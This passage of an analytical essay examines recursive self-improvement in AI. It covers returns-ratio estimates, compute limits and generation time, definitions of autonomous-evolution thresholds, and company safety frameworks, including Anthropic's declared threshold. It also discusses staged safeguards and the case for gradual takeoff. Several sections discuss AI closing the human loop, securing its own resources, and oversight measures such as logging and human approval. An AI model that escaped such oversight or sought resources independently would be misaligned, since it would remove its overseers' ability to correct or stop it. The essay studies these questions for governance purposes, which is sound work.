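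Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express the same condition through the returns ratio, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Since p = 1 + β(r − 1), the returns ratio and the growth exponent pass 1 together but otherwise differ. If β is 0.5, for example, a returns ratio of 1.4 gives an exponent of 1.2. Ord's paper uses r for the exponent, so its values of r are not comparable with Eth and Davidson's.

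Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the papers needed rise only from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continues, all the doublings together take no more than eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last. The threshold, exactly twice as many, corresponds to r = 1.

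Software can improve quickly even when r is below 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would then improve about 30-fold in less than a year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to the present rate of progress from software and hardware combined. If r were 3, the second doubling would take 19 days and the fifth less than five days.

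### Estimates of the returns ratio

No field has yet handed all its research to AI, so researchers estimate r from past human research. If efficiency doubles every nine months while cumulative research effort doubles every twelve, r is 12/9, or 1.33.

Thorstad's main objection to an intelligence explosion is that good ideas become harder to find. One of his examples is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and the industry kept up the pace only by greatly increasing the labour and money it spent. But diminishing returns don't settle the question, because the returns ratio, r, can stay well above 1 even as ideas get much harder to find, as it did here. Chip density doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while an 18-fold rise in effort is about four doublings,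 so r was around 5. Eth and Davidson likewise give values of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips, although they warn that these may be too high because they count gains from larger factories and practice as gains from research.

For software, the margin is smaller. Eth and Davidson report Epoch AI's central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical constraints. For computer vision, which they consider the most relevant of these fields, the estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

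Eth and Davidson then raise their best guess for r to between 1 and 4, because better prompts, tools and fine-tuning might double it, and new capabilities that efficiency figures miss might also double it. They halve this to between 0.5 and 2 because compute grew throughout the historical period but would not grow in their scenario. They give a 30% to 60% probability that software progress would accelerate after full automation if hardware stayed the same. Both adjustments are sensible but are matters of judgement, and each is larger than the gap between the computer-vision estimate and 1.

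More recent estimates are no more decisive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which gives a growth exponent of 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency would then take about 76% as long as the previous one. If the first took 4.5 months, roughly the present pace, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

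However, the 90% ranges for two of the three areas extend well below 1, so the data are also compatible with a fizzle. The λ value of 1.40 is also peculiar, because duplicated effort should keep λ at or below 1. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The returns ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. Halving both λ and β would leave r unchanged but halve the difference, so the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

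### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

These calculations assume that AI already does all the research and that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds the second assumption implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute.

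Research then needs both to grow quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and everything waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. How much the remaining human tasks hold research back depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. If L is now the human labour available and α is the share of tasks AI can do, research output cannot exceed

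L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises this ceiling almost sixfold. Acceleration in the model therefore does not require full automation, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

Capability and efficiency each have their own returns ratio, and growth accelerates in the long run only if both ratios are above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew the inputs from their plausible ranges. He stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress is the input that matters most. No simulation accelerated when it was in the slowest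 fifth of its range, and 85% did when it was in the fastest fifth. Better data on that rate would remove about 45% of the model's uncertainty. The model does not cover the compute that researchers need for experiments, which could matter just as much.

### Whether experiments need more compute

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, a million extra AI researchers with no extra compute would mostly be waiting to run experiments. Extra labour would then add nothing, so in the growth equation λ would in effect fall to zero and p to 1 − β, which is below 1.

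Efficiency gains might not relieve the shortage if experiments have to grow with the frontier model. Suppose that a lab can run 100 experiments at once and that its software becomes ten times as efficient. It can now run 1,000 experiments of the same size, but it can also train a frontier model that would previously have taken ten times the compute. If an experiment is informative only when it is, say, a hundredth of the size of the frontier model, each experiment has to grow tenfold as well, and the lab can still run only 100.

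Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well research labour can substitute for compute. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so feedback could accelerate on fixed hardware. When they allowed for experiments that grow with frontier models, the elasticity of substitution was near zero, so extra labour achieved little without extra compute. Their data were limited, particularly on wages and research compute, and they plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity more directly.

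There is some evidence for each model. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also catch more bugs before a run starts and stop uninformative runs early. On the other hand, the search that found Lion produced many programs that did well on small tasks but badly on larger ones. Chan and colleagues add that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, gives large gains at high levels of compute but relatively small ones at low levels, so a lab that relied on small experiments could have underestimated it. Some kinds of improvement probably transfer well from small experiments and others don't. If so, fixed compute would slow the feedback without stopping it, but it is unknown whether the slowdown would be enough to bring r below 1.

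### The time each round takes

In the growth equation, research speeds up as soon as A rises. In practice, an AI system has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can help. Ord calls the time for one pass around this loop the "generation time", a term from the study of populations and chain reactions, and argues that models of self-improvement have neglected it.

Growth in separate rounds can reach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds happen before that date. If A grows continuously, with dA/dt = A², and starts at 1, it becomes infinite after one year. If the gain of A² instead arrives all at once at the end of each year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This is extremely fast, but A remains finite after any number of years, because a finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity.

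Ord's theorem states the condition exactly. Let Tₙ be the length of the n-th round and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. A becomes infinite in finite time if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

Infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite period only if they shorten fast enough. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year, 1/8 year and so on take two years in total. If they instead last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, the total grows without limit, even though each round is shorter than the last.

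The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process of the second kind in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers take over the work of improving computer chips and that the first doubling of computing speed takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half, and computing speed would become infinite after four years. Solomonoff's series meets Ord's condition because the generation time halves every round. The series leaves out the growing difficulty of making better chips, the time needed to build factories, and physical limits.

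Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings proceed as before and take just under four years. After that, speed doubles every month, so growth is exponential, with no vertical asymptote. Speed still increases about 4,000-fold a year, and by the end of the fifth year computers would be around 260,000 times as fast as at the start.

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time. Some loops take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting its own prompts and tools, but they improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and their gains would soon run out if nothing else changed. Improving the main training process takes months, and a new generation of chip-making equipment can take decades. He sketches a path in which growth speeds up as AI takes over more of the work, settles into a much faster exponential once the generation time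 reaches its minimum, and levels off as A approaches its limit.

The theorem rules out a vertical asymptote when generation time has a minimum, but we can infer very little from it about how fast or dangerous the growth would be. In one of Ord's examples, round n lasts 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two years, but it never reaches infinity in finite time. In another, the rounds shorten very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and round n adds only 1/n to A. This process reaches a singularity after about a century, but its first four rounds raise A only from 1 to about 3.1. Anyone living through the first process would find it far more drastic than the second, even though only the second has a singularity. Even a constant tenfold speed-up of research, with no further acceleration, would fit a decade of progress into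 each year.

### What a better optimiser could do

A better optimiser feeds back into AI research by shortening training. A developer might spend 120 days on each round, with 90 for training and 30 for choosing the design, preparing data and testing the result. An optimiser that trains 1.4 times as fast, the largest advantage over AdamW that Wen and colleagues measured, would cut training to 64 days and the whole round to 94. If the developer then found nine more optimisers, each 1.4 times as fast as the last, which is a very generous assumption, training would fall to about three days, but the round would still take 33. Further optimisers could save at most about three more days per round. Because no round can take less than 30 days, the total time grows without limit as rounds are added.

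Training time cannot fall to zero either. A better optimiser reduces the number of steps, but the steps have to run one after another, and in each one the hardware has to compute a gradient and move data between chips. Searching for the next optimiser also takes time, even with small proxy tasks, because somebody has to check that the result works on a large model.

Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about shortening the rounds. If each training run takes 90% as long as the one before and the first takes two months, all the runs together take less than 20 months, however many there are. At 75%, they take less than eight months. To shorten the runs, the developer has to use part of each efficiency gain to save time. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a factor of ten for training a stronger model. That could work for several rounds, and those rounds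 might be the ones that matter most. For the argument to hold in the long run, the time for training, and for everything else in the round, has to keep falling towards zero.

### How the scale changes the curve

All of these results depend on A, and there is no agreed way to measure it. The same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. In chess, for example, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by 1.78 each year.

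This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He cites a survey which found that exponential growth in compute had brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks, and he concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Ord points out that chess progress is linear only because Elo is a logarithm of playing strength. But Thorstad's challenge applies equally to people who predict explosive growth in intelligence, because they have to say what a doubling of intelligence means. The number of transistors on leading chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

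Eth and Davidson count a new capability as a doubling of software if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the old system would. This gives the growth equation a definite meaning, but such doublings are hard to measure in practice and are a poor guide to what the system could do outside research.

Even among efficiency measures, the choice can determine whether r is above 1. Suppose that developers get the same performance from a model half the size. Each copy takes half the compute to run, so running efficiency doubles, and with it the number of AI researchers that can work at once. Training efficiency quadruples, because the smaller model also needs about half as much data. If all progress were of this kind, a returns ratio of 1.4 for training efficiency would be only 0.7 for running efficiency.

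Most published estimates of r, including the one for computer vision, use training efficiency. Eth and Davidson expect running efficiency to grow at a similar rate, because some improvements reduce only the compute needed to run a model. In image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. Tadepalli's one direct estimate for running efficiency would put r at about 1.36, but it comes from a small set of openly available models over a short period. When he combines it with three estimates for training efficiency, r falls to 1.07. With values this close to 1, a modest difference between the two measures is enough to change the prediction from accelerating progress to slowing progress.

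The choice of scale affects whether A's growth is exponential more than it affects whether A reaches infinity. If A grows without limit by some date, its logarithm does too, so switching between playing strength and Elo would not create or remove a singularity. But some scales have a maximum. Suppose a system fails once in 100 tasks, then once in 1,000, then once in 10,000. The average number of tasks between failures multiplies by ten each time and could in principle go to infinity, while the success rate goes from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99% and can never pass 100%. A singularity in the number of tasks between failures would mean only that the system had stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind, and it might still be unable to do harder ones.

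## What could count as a threshold of autonomous evolution

A threshold of autonomous evolution would be a point beyond which AI systems go on developing without people. This differs from accelerating growth, which can happen while people still do part of the research and can fade after they have stopped. The threshold has no agreed definition. It could mean at least five things, and a system might reach one of them without coming near the others.

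### Five meanings

In biology, evolution requires copying, variation that the copies inherit, and selection. It is autonomous in the sense used here if no person chooses which variants survive. Evolution doesn't require intelligence or progress, since cave fish that lose their eyes over many generations have evolved too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares one kind of recursive self-improvement to genetic evolution, with an AI system's code and design in place of genes. The comparison is loose because mutations happen without regard to their effects, while a coding agent usually edits a program to improve it. In most laboratories, people also decide which version to keep.

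In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann proposed another threshold. He wondered why machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves, while living things can have descendants more complex than they are. His answer was a critical size, which *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) calls the complexity threshold. Below it, in von Neumann's words, "the process of synthesis is degenerative", and each machine makes a simpler one, but above it the process can become "explosive", with each machine making one more complex than itself.

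A made-up rule shows how much could depend on a small difference. Suppose a machine of complexity c always builds one of complexity c²/10, so the critical size is 10. A machine at 9 builds one at 8.1, and after four generations the line is down to 1.9. A machine at 11 builds one at 12.1, and its line reaches 46 in the same time, although the two original machines would have looked much alike. However, von Neumann never explained how to measure complexity, beyond describing it as "the potentiality to do things", so nobody can say where the critical size lies for AI.

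Von Neumann worked out that a self-reproducing machine needs a working body and a tape that describes it. The machine follows the tape to build a new body, then gives the new machine a copy of the tape. A change to the tape therefore alters the offspring, which pass it on. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suspect that self-improving AI needs something similar, which they call introspection, the ability to simulate its own workings and evaluate changes to them. They prove that a program with this ability can exist, but that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. In their view, current language models fall short, partly because they lack full access to their own parameters and workings.

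The proofs concern idealised programs, and for real AI the requirement of a complete self-description is only a hypothesis. It seems too strict for anything larger than a single program. People have built better AI for decades without a complete description of their own brains, and animals have evolved without reading their own genomes.

A third possible threshold is closure, the point at which no step in the improvement loop needs a person. Whether a loop is closed depends on what counts as a step, since a person might set the goal once, approve every change, or only be able to switch the system off. If each round would finish without anyone acting, the loop is closed, even if someone could intervene. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a weaker notion of autonomy, in which AI does much of the work of producing, testing and installing improvements under limited human direction.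 It sensibly requires anyone using the term to specify how much people are still involved, and where.

Growth is self-sustaining if each round of improvement yields at least as large a gain as the last, without extra staff or hardware from outside. Whether a system meets this condition also depends on the scale used, because gains that stay equal in points shrink as percentages.

Finally, a system could become independent in resources by securing its own computing power and energy. A program that earns money and rents servers would be a step towards this, but it would still depend on the people who run data centres, power stations and chip factories. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, AI could improve itself autonomously without this kind of independence.

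### Three cases

Three cases help to separate these meanings. The first is an experiment in which Metz and colleagues had ten learned optimisers train one another. The second is a laboratory like today's leading ones, where AI writes most of the code but people choose the directions. The third is an imaginary laboratory with no human researchers, where AI proposes, runs and judges all the research and an owner funds it.

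| Threshold | Optimisers that train one another | AI writes most code, people choose directions | No researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Almost fully | No, because people select | Only if variants compete |
| Complexity threshold | Partly: better successors of a fixed form | Laboratory as a whole, yes; AI alone, unproven | Only if successors keep improving |
| Closure | Yes, for ten days | No | Yes, for research |
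| Self-sustaining growth | Perhaps, for part of the run | Possible but unproven | Not guaranteed |
| Independence in resources | No | No | No |

The optimisers came close to evolving in the biologist's sense. Copies of better optimisers replaced worse ones, and each copy inherited everything its original had learned. Nobody picked the winners directly, but people wrote the test that selected them, and most of the variation came from training rather than chance, so the match is imperfect. This population was no danger to anyone, because the optimisers could only turn gradients into parameter changes and ran on processors that people could take away at any time. Whether an evolving population is dangerous depends on what its members can become, and the fixed form of these optimisers left them very little room to change.

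The second case is close to current practice. An OpenAI employee quoted by Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, described the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with AI systems running experiments that people direct. Such a laboratory produces a more capable model every few months, but laboratories did that before AI gave them much help, so this does not show that AI alone has passed von Neumann's threshold. Growth could still become self-sustaining if AI raises the yield of each round while people continue to choose the directions. In Tadepalli's model, research can accelerate well before full automation.

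The laboratory with no researchers has a closed loop by assumption, but each round might still yield less improvement than the last, or the successors might even be worse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang discuss model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose variety from one generation to the next. A laboratory with this problem would be below von Neumann's threshold even though its loop was closed. A closed laboratory also might not evolve in the biologist's sense. If the AI carefully designs one successor at a time, which is probably the case that worries people most, there is no population for selection to act on.

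A system could therefore reach these thresholds in different orders. AIDE², which spent eight days rewriting a research agent, closed its loop without any proof that this produced a better improver. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, also stresses this gap. A laboratory full of people might reach self-sustaining growth long before closure. Some computer viruses have become partly independent without improving at all. Polymorphic viruses alter their own code and spread by using the computing power of other people's machines without their consent. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe a three-level classification in which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put such viruses at the lowest level, as programs that modify themselves without necessarily getting better at anything.

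### Which thresholds are sharp

Closure is a sharp threshold once people have agreed on what belongs to the loop, because a single compulsory human approval keeps the loop open. People will be more tempted to remove that approval as AI improves, because human review takes up a larger share of each round when the rest of the work speeds up. If a round takes 21 days of machine time and seven days of human review, removing the review shortens it from 28 days to 21. Once the machine time is down to one day, removing the review shortens the round from eight days to one.

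Self-sustaining growth also has an exact boundary, on a given scale, but crossing it may produce no visible change. Suppose two systems each gain 10% in their first round. In one, each later percentage gain is 99% of the one before, and in the other it is 101%. After ten rounds, they stand at 2.49 and 2.70 times their starting levels, a difference that current measurements could easily miss. The second system will grow without limit, while the first will eventually level off at about 17,000 times its starting level. Staying below the threshold would therefore not rule out very large growth.

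Von Neumann's threshold is sharp in principle, but it can't be used as a test until somebody finds a way to measure complexity. Evolution is partly a matter of degree, because a system either copies itself or doesn't, but people can influence selection a great deal or hardly at all. Independence in resources is entirely a matter of degree, ranging from a program with a bank account to one that could keep a chip factory running.

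### The thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

AI companies need a more practical threshold. The three leading American developers publish frameworks that specify when an AI's abilities would call for stronger safeguards, and all three frameworks cover the automation of AI research. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) compares their current thresholds.

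OpenAI places fully automated AI research and development at the level it calls Critical. One indicator is that improvements from one model generation to the next consistently take a fifth as long as equivalent work did in 2024. At this level, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has defined suitable safeguards and security controls.

Google DeepMind sets its threshold at AI fully automating the work of a Google team that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. DeepMind says it is concerned that stronger successor systems could appear faster than effective defences against them.

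Anthropic's policy contains two routes to the threshold, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out in more detail. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that a single year brings what would take two at the baseline rate. Three further conditions apply to the second route:

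- The doubling must hold against two baselines, namely the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has observed without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

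Anthropic notes that doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. In Jones's equation, if λ is 0.5 because researchers often duplicate each other's work, their productivity has to quadruple for the pace of progress to double.

All three companies have a threshold that resembles closure, because it requires AI to replace a whole team or all the researchers. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds depend on prices as well as abilities because of their cost conditions. Suppose an AI system could already do a team's work, but at four times the cost. If its running costs halve every four months, it will meet the cost condition after eight months without becoming more capable.

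The measures of pace don't correspond exactly to any of the five meanings. A laboratory could double its pace once and then stay at that speed, without any further feedback. Anthropic's last condition excludes that case, so its second route comes closest to self-sustaining growth. None of the three thresholds requires AI to secure its own resources. This is reasonable, because a system could produce a dangerous successor while its owner still paid for its electricity.

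Anthropic has changed its threshold several times. It once had two levels, one for automating entry-level research and a higher one for causing a dramatic acceleration. The higher level compared a year's growth in effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) with two years' growth at the average rate from 2018 to early 2024. Such a baseline gets out of date because progress may speed up for reasons unrelated to automation. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a third version of the policy, which it describes as voluntary, and the version now in force took effect on 8 July. According to The Rundown AI, the company acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to apply.

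### Anthropic's statement of 10 November 2026

Anthropic announced in the documents for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold. Zinner traces how the wording changed. The first filing, on 26 October, warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, the company added that this had already occurred. In the amendment of 10 November, it declared the threshold met, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

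A day earlier, in the document accompanying its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That is compatible with the later statement, which concerns where the company expects its research to go rather than a single model. The policy allows for both, because under the second route it is enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling.

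The statement is evidence of what Anthropic expects, but it doesn't establish that progress has doubled. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic expects to bring acceleration, how much, or when. Outsiders cannot check the forecast because Anthropic has withheld forecasts for future models, along with other material it thinks could help competitors. The timing is also some reason for caution. The company was about a week from its listing and seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, as Salvaggio notes, and rapid progress may well attract investors. However, companies must disclose serious risks in such filings, and Anthropic presented the acceleration as one. It warned that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes over more of the work.

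The judgement was close. In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while the evaluator METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own unpublished figures. The risk can hardly differ between 1.97 and 2, but under the policy that difference decides whether the threshold has been met.

### Definitions and ladders from outside the companies

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes recursive self-improvement as the full automation of AI research and development, "whereby no human intervention is needed". This definition requires closure, and it is stricter than the one based on a better improver. In the institute's usage, today's laboratories have AI research automation but not recursive self-improvement, since people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The advantage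 of this definition is that an inspector could check it by finding out who has to act in each round. But it leaves out whether the loop makes progress, so a closed loop that produced steadily worse models would qualify. A laboratory where AI did 99% of the work at great speed would not qualify, because it would still need people.

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Rundown AI reports that it has five levels.

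1. AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
2. AI diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. AI decides what the model learns next.
4. AI also decides how the model adapts after its release.
5. AI can redesign the improvement process itself.

Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* mentions the rising cost of developing advanced models as one motive for the project. Of the 491 existing papers the researchers placed on their ladder, 75.4% were at the two lowest levels and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, were at Level 5.

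The ladder ranks systems by what they may change, not by how well the changes work, so the large number of papers at the top level is less alarming than it sounds. A program that is free to redesign its own improvement process, and makes it worse, is still at Level 5. The roadmap treats sustained gains over successive generations of models as an open problem. Level 5 also does not imply closure, because people can still set the objectives, protect the tests, grant access to resources and veto releases. The ladder is useful for describing how much a system controls, but a company could not sensibly use it as a warning sign.

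*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a rival roadmap from November, has seven milestones and treats the two questions in its title separately. It also distinguishes optimisation for a single task from lasting improvement of a system, and both from recursive self-improvement. Separating the questions seems wise, since an improvement driven by an AI can be trivial compared with one driven by a person.

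The American Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* starts from the view that progress will probably come from compounding improvements in models, their tools and the software that connects them, rather than from a single breakthrough. The institute finds no consensus on what signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause in development, and it plans to work out thresholds and escalation procedures with developers, evaluators and governments. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Asking about configurations is promising because the same model poses a different risk when it has its own computing budget than when people approve every run. The initiative has not yet proposed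 a numerical threshold.

### Where to draw a line on a slope

Most of these thresholds mark a point in a gradual increase, and setting one too low or too high does harm. If any contribution by AI to its own development counted, AlphaEvolve would have crossed the threshold when its faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Companies would then have to apply emergency safeguards to routine engineering, which would waste effort and lead people to ignore warnings.

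A threshold set too late leaves too little time to respond. Suppose a company's pace of progress starts at the normal rate and grows by 5% a month, doubling after about 14 months. If the evidence takes six months to come in, the pace has reached 2.7 times normal by the time the company learns of the doubling. If better security then takes a year to build, the pace is 4.8 times normal when it is ready, nearly the fivefold speed in OpenAI's indicator. To have the security ready by the doubling, the company would have had to start a year earlier, when its six-month-old figures showed no acceleration.

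The numbers are invented, but such delays do occur. Zinner points out that a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place, and Anthropic concedes that much of its own evidence comes from "lagging indicators". Acting on expectations is therefore defensible, though harder to check. Outside reviewers would need to see a company's forecast, because it could then trigger or postpone the company's safeguards.

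Decision theory offers a rule for how sure a company should be. If E is the loss from applying a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary, and L is the loss from lacking one that was necessary, the company should act once the probability that it is needed exceeds

E/(E + L)

Keeping detailed logs costs little. If being without them when they matter would be 99 times as bad as keeping them needlessly, a company should start keeping them when the probability reaches 1%. Halting development costs far more. If halting needlessly would be as bad as failing to halt when necessary, the company should wait until the probability reaches 50%. Nobody knows these losses precisely. A company will also tend to count its own losses in full and the public's only in part, so left to itself it will probably act too late.

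OpenAI now gives its models a self-improvement score, which rose from 41.7% for GPT-5.5 to 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Huxiu warns against reading the score as the percentage of the way to recursive self-improvement, because OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. The score measures how well a model can take part in AI research, but not whether an improved system is better at making the next improvement.

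### Safeguards that tighten in steps

The rule also suggests limiting the damage from errors by introducing inexpensive safeguards early and saving the expensive ones for when the danger is more likely. Anthropic once organised its whole policy this way. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes AI Safety Levels, whose standards became stricter as models became more capable, starting with a level for systems as limited as chess programs.

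Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026) contains a detailed five-step proposal of this type for self-improvement, published in July. It criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans for focusing on model capabilities and catastrophic risks without controlling the separate parts of the improvement loop.

| What the AI does | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
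| Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and stored logs |
| Proposes its own hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limited access to resources and compulsory outside tests |
| Most of the research and development process | A special licence and continuous audits |
| Full recursive self-improvement | In principle, a ban on unsupervised development; the highest security and joint international assessment for every experiment |

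Most of the systems in the earlier experiments would fall on the second or third step, where the safeguards are light enough for a university group to manage. The proposal adds four gates that restrict what the AI may modify, control its access to important resources, prevent one system from running every part of the loop, and require a person to approve every major change before deployment.

People could still disagree about the boundaries in a scheme like this, such as when AI has taken on "most" of the research. Misjudging one of these boundaries would do less harm than misjudging a single threshold, because neighbouring steps have similar safeguards. The scheme's weakness is that institutions rarely work fast enough to keep up with rapid progress. A laboratory that passed from the third step to the fifth within a few months, for example, would need a licence, an audit system and an international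 assessment almost at once. The stricter steps are therefore useful only if somebody prepares for them in advance.

Anthropic's plans for its threshold include logging all critical development activity, a state it calls "eyes on everything", and using AI to look for threats from insiders, including other AI systems. The company also plans more ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, and risk reports with outside review. These plans would make a partly automated laboratory easier to supervise, but they don't require people to remain in the loop.

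The July proposal does require that, since people must approve every major change. Closure would then depend on what people decide as well as on what AI can do, and one company's decision would not bind its competitors. According to the Huxiu article, no leading AI company had yet slowed its development on its own because of a warning about risk. Anthropic publishes recommendations for the whole industry that are more demanding than its own plans, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

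## The argument that the change will be gradual

Safeguards that tighten in steps are useful only if AI development passes through those steps and people notice when it does. Many researchers expect that it will. Their argument has four premises, though few writers state them all together.

1. AI already does many small parts of the work of designing AI.
2. A weaker version of an ability usually comes before a strong one, so AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it.
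3. Research needs many different inputs, and speeding up one of them leaves the others as limits.
4. Returns diminish as the easy ideas run out.

Early automation and weak versions provide the intermediate stages. Bottlenecks and diminishing returns explain why no single stage should bring a leap.

### Automation in small pieces

Woodside's *Examples of AI Improving AI* collects 39 cases in which AI systems helped improve AI systems or the hardware they run on. In one case, GPT-4 searched for neural network architectures. In others, language models helped run machine-learning experiments, debugged code that language models had written, or produced training data for a stronger model. Three of the ten newest entries are about finding better prompts. Woodside last updated the catalogue in October 2023, so it predates nearly all of today's research agents.

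The catalogue shows that AI was helping in many parts of the field well before it could do a researcher's job. It doesn't measure how much AI helped in each case, and a list of published papers will grow as the subject becomes popular, whether or not the methods matter.

Many small aids may never add up to a system that replaces researchers. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (Interconnects, March 2026), gives this doubt some support. AutoML caused immense excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his job. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did the engineering well but produced papers that the reviewers rejected.

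However, these aids together now seem to help a good deal. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation of Anthropic by the evaluator METR. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, the pace without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR's estimate is rough, since different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace.

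Some people in the industry expect small aids to lead to AI that replaces researchers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in May that an AI model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a demonstration with a model behind the frontier (he gives his reasons in *Import AI 455*). But the argument for gradual change doesn't depend on this. If small aids never replace researchers, AI progress may speed up somewhat and then level off, which would be a smaller change but still a gradual one.

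### Weak versions first

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will usually make the worse version first. He therefore expects AI to speed up AI research slightly, then significantly, and only then radically.

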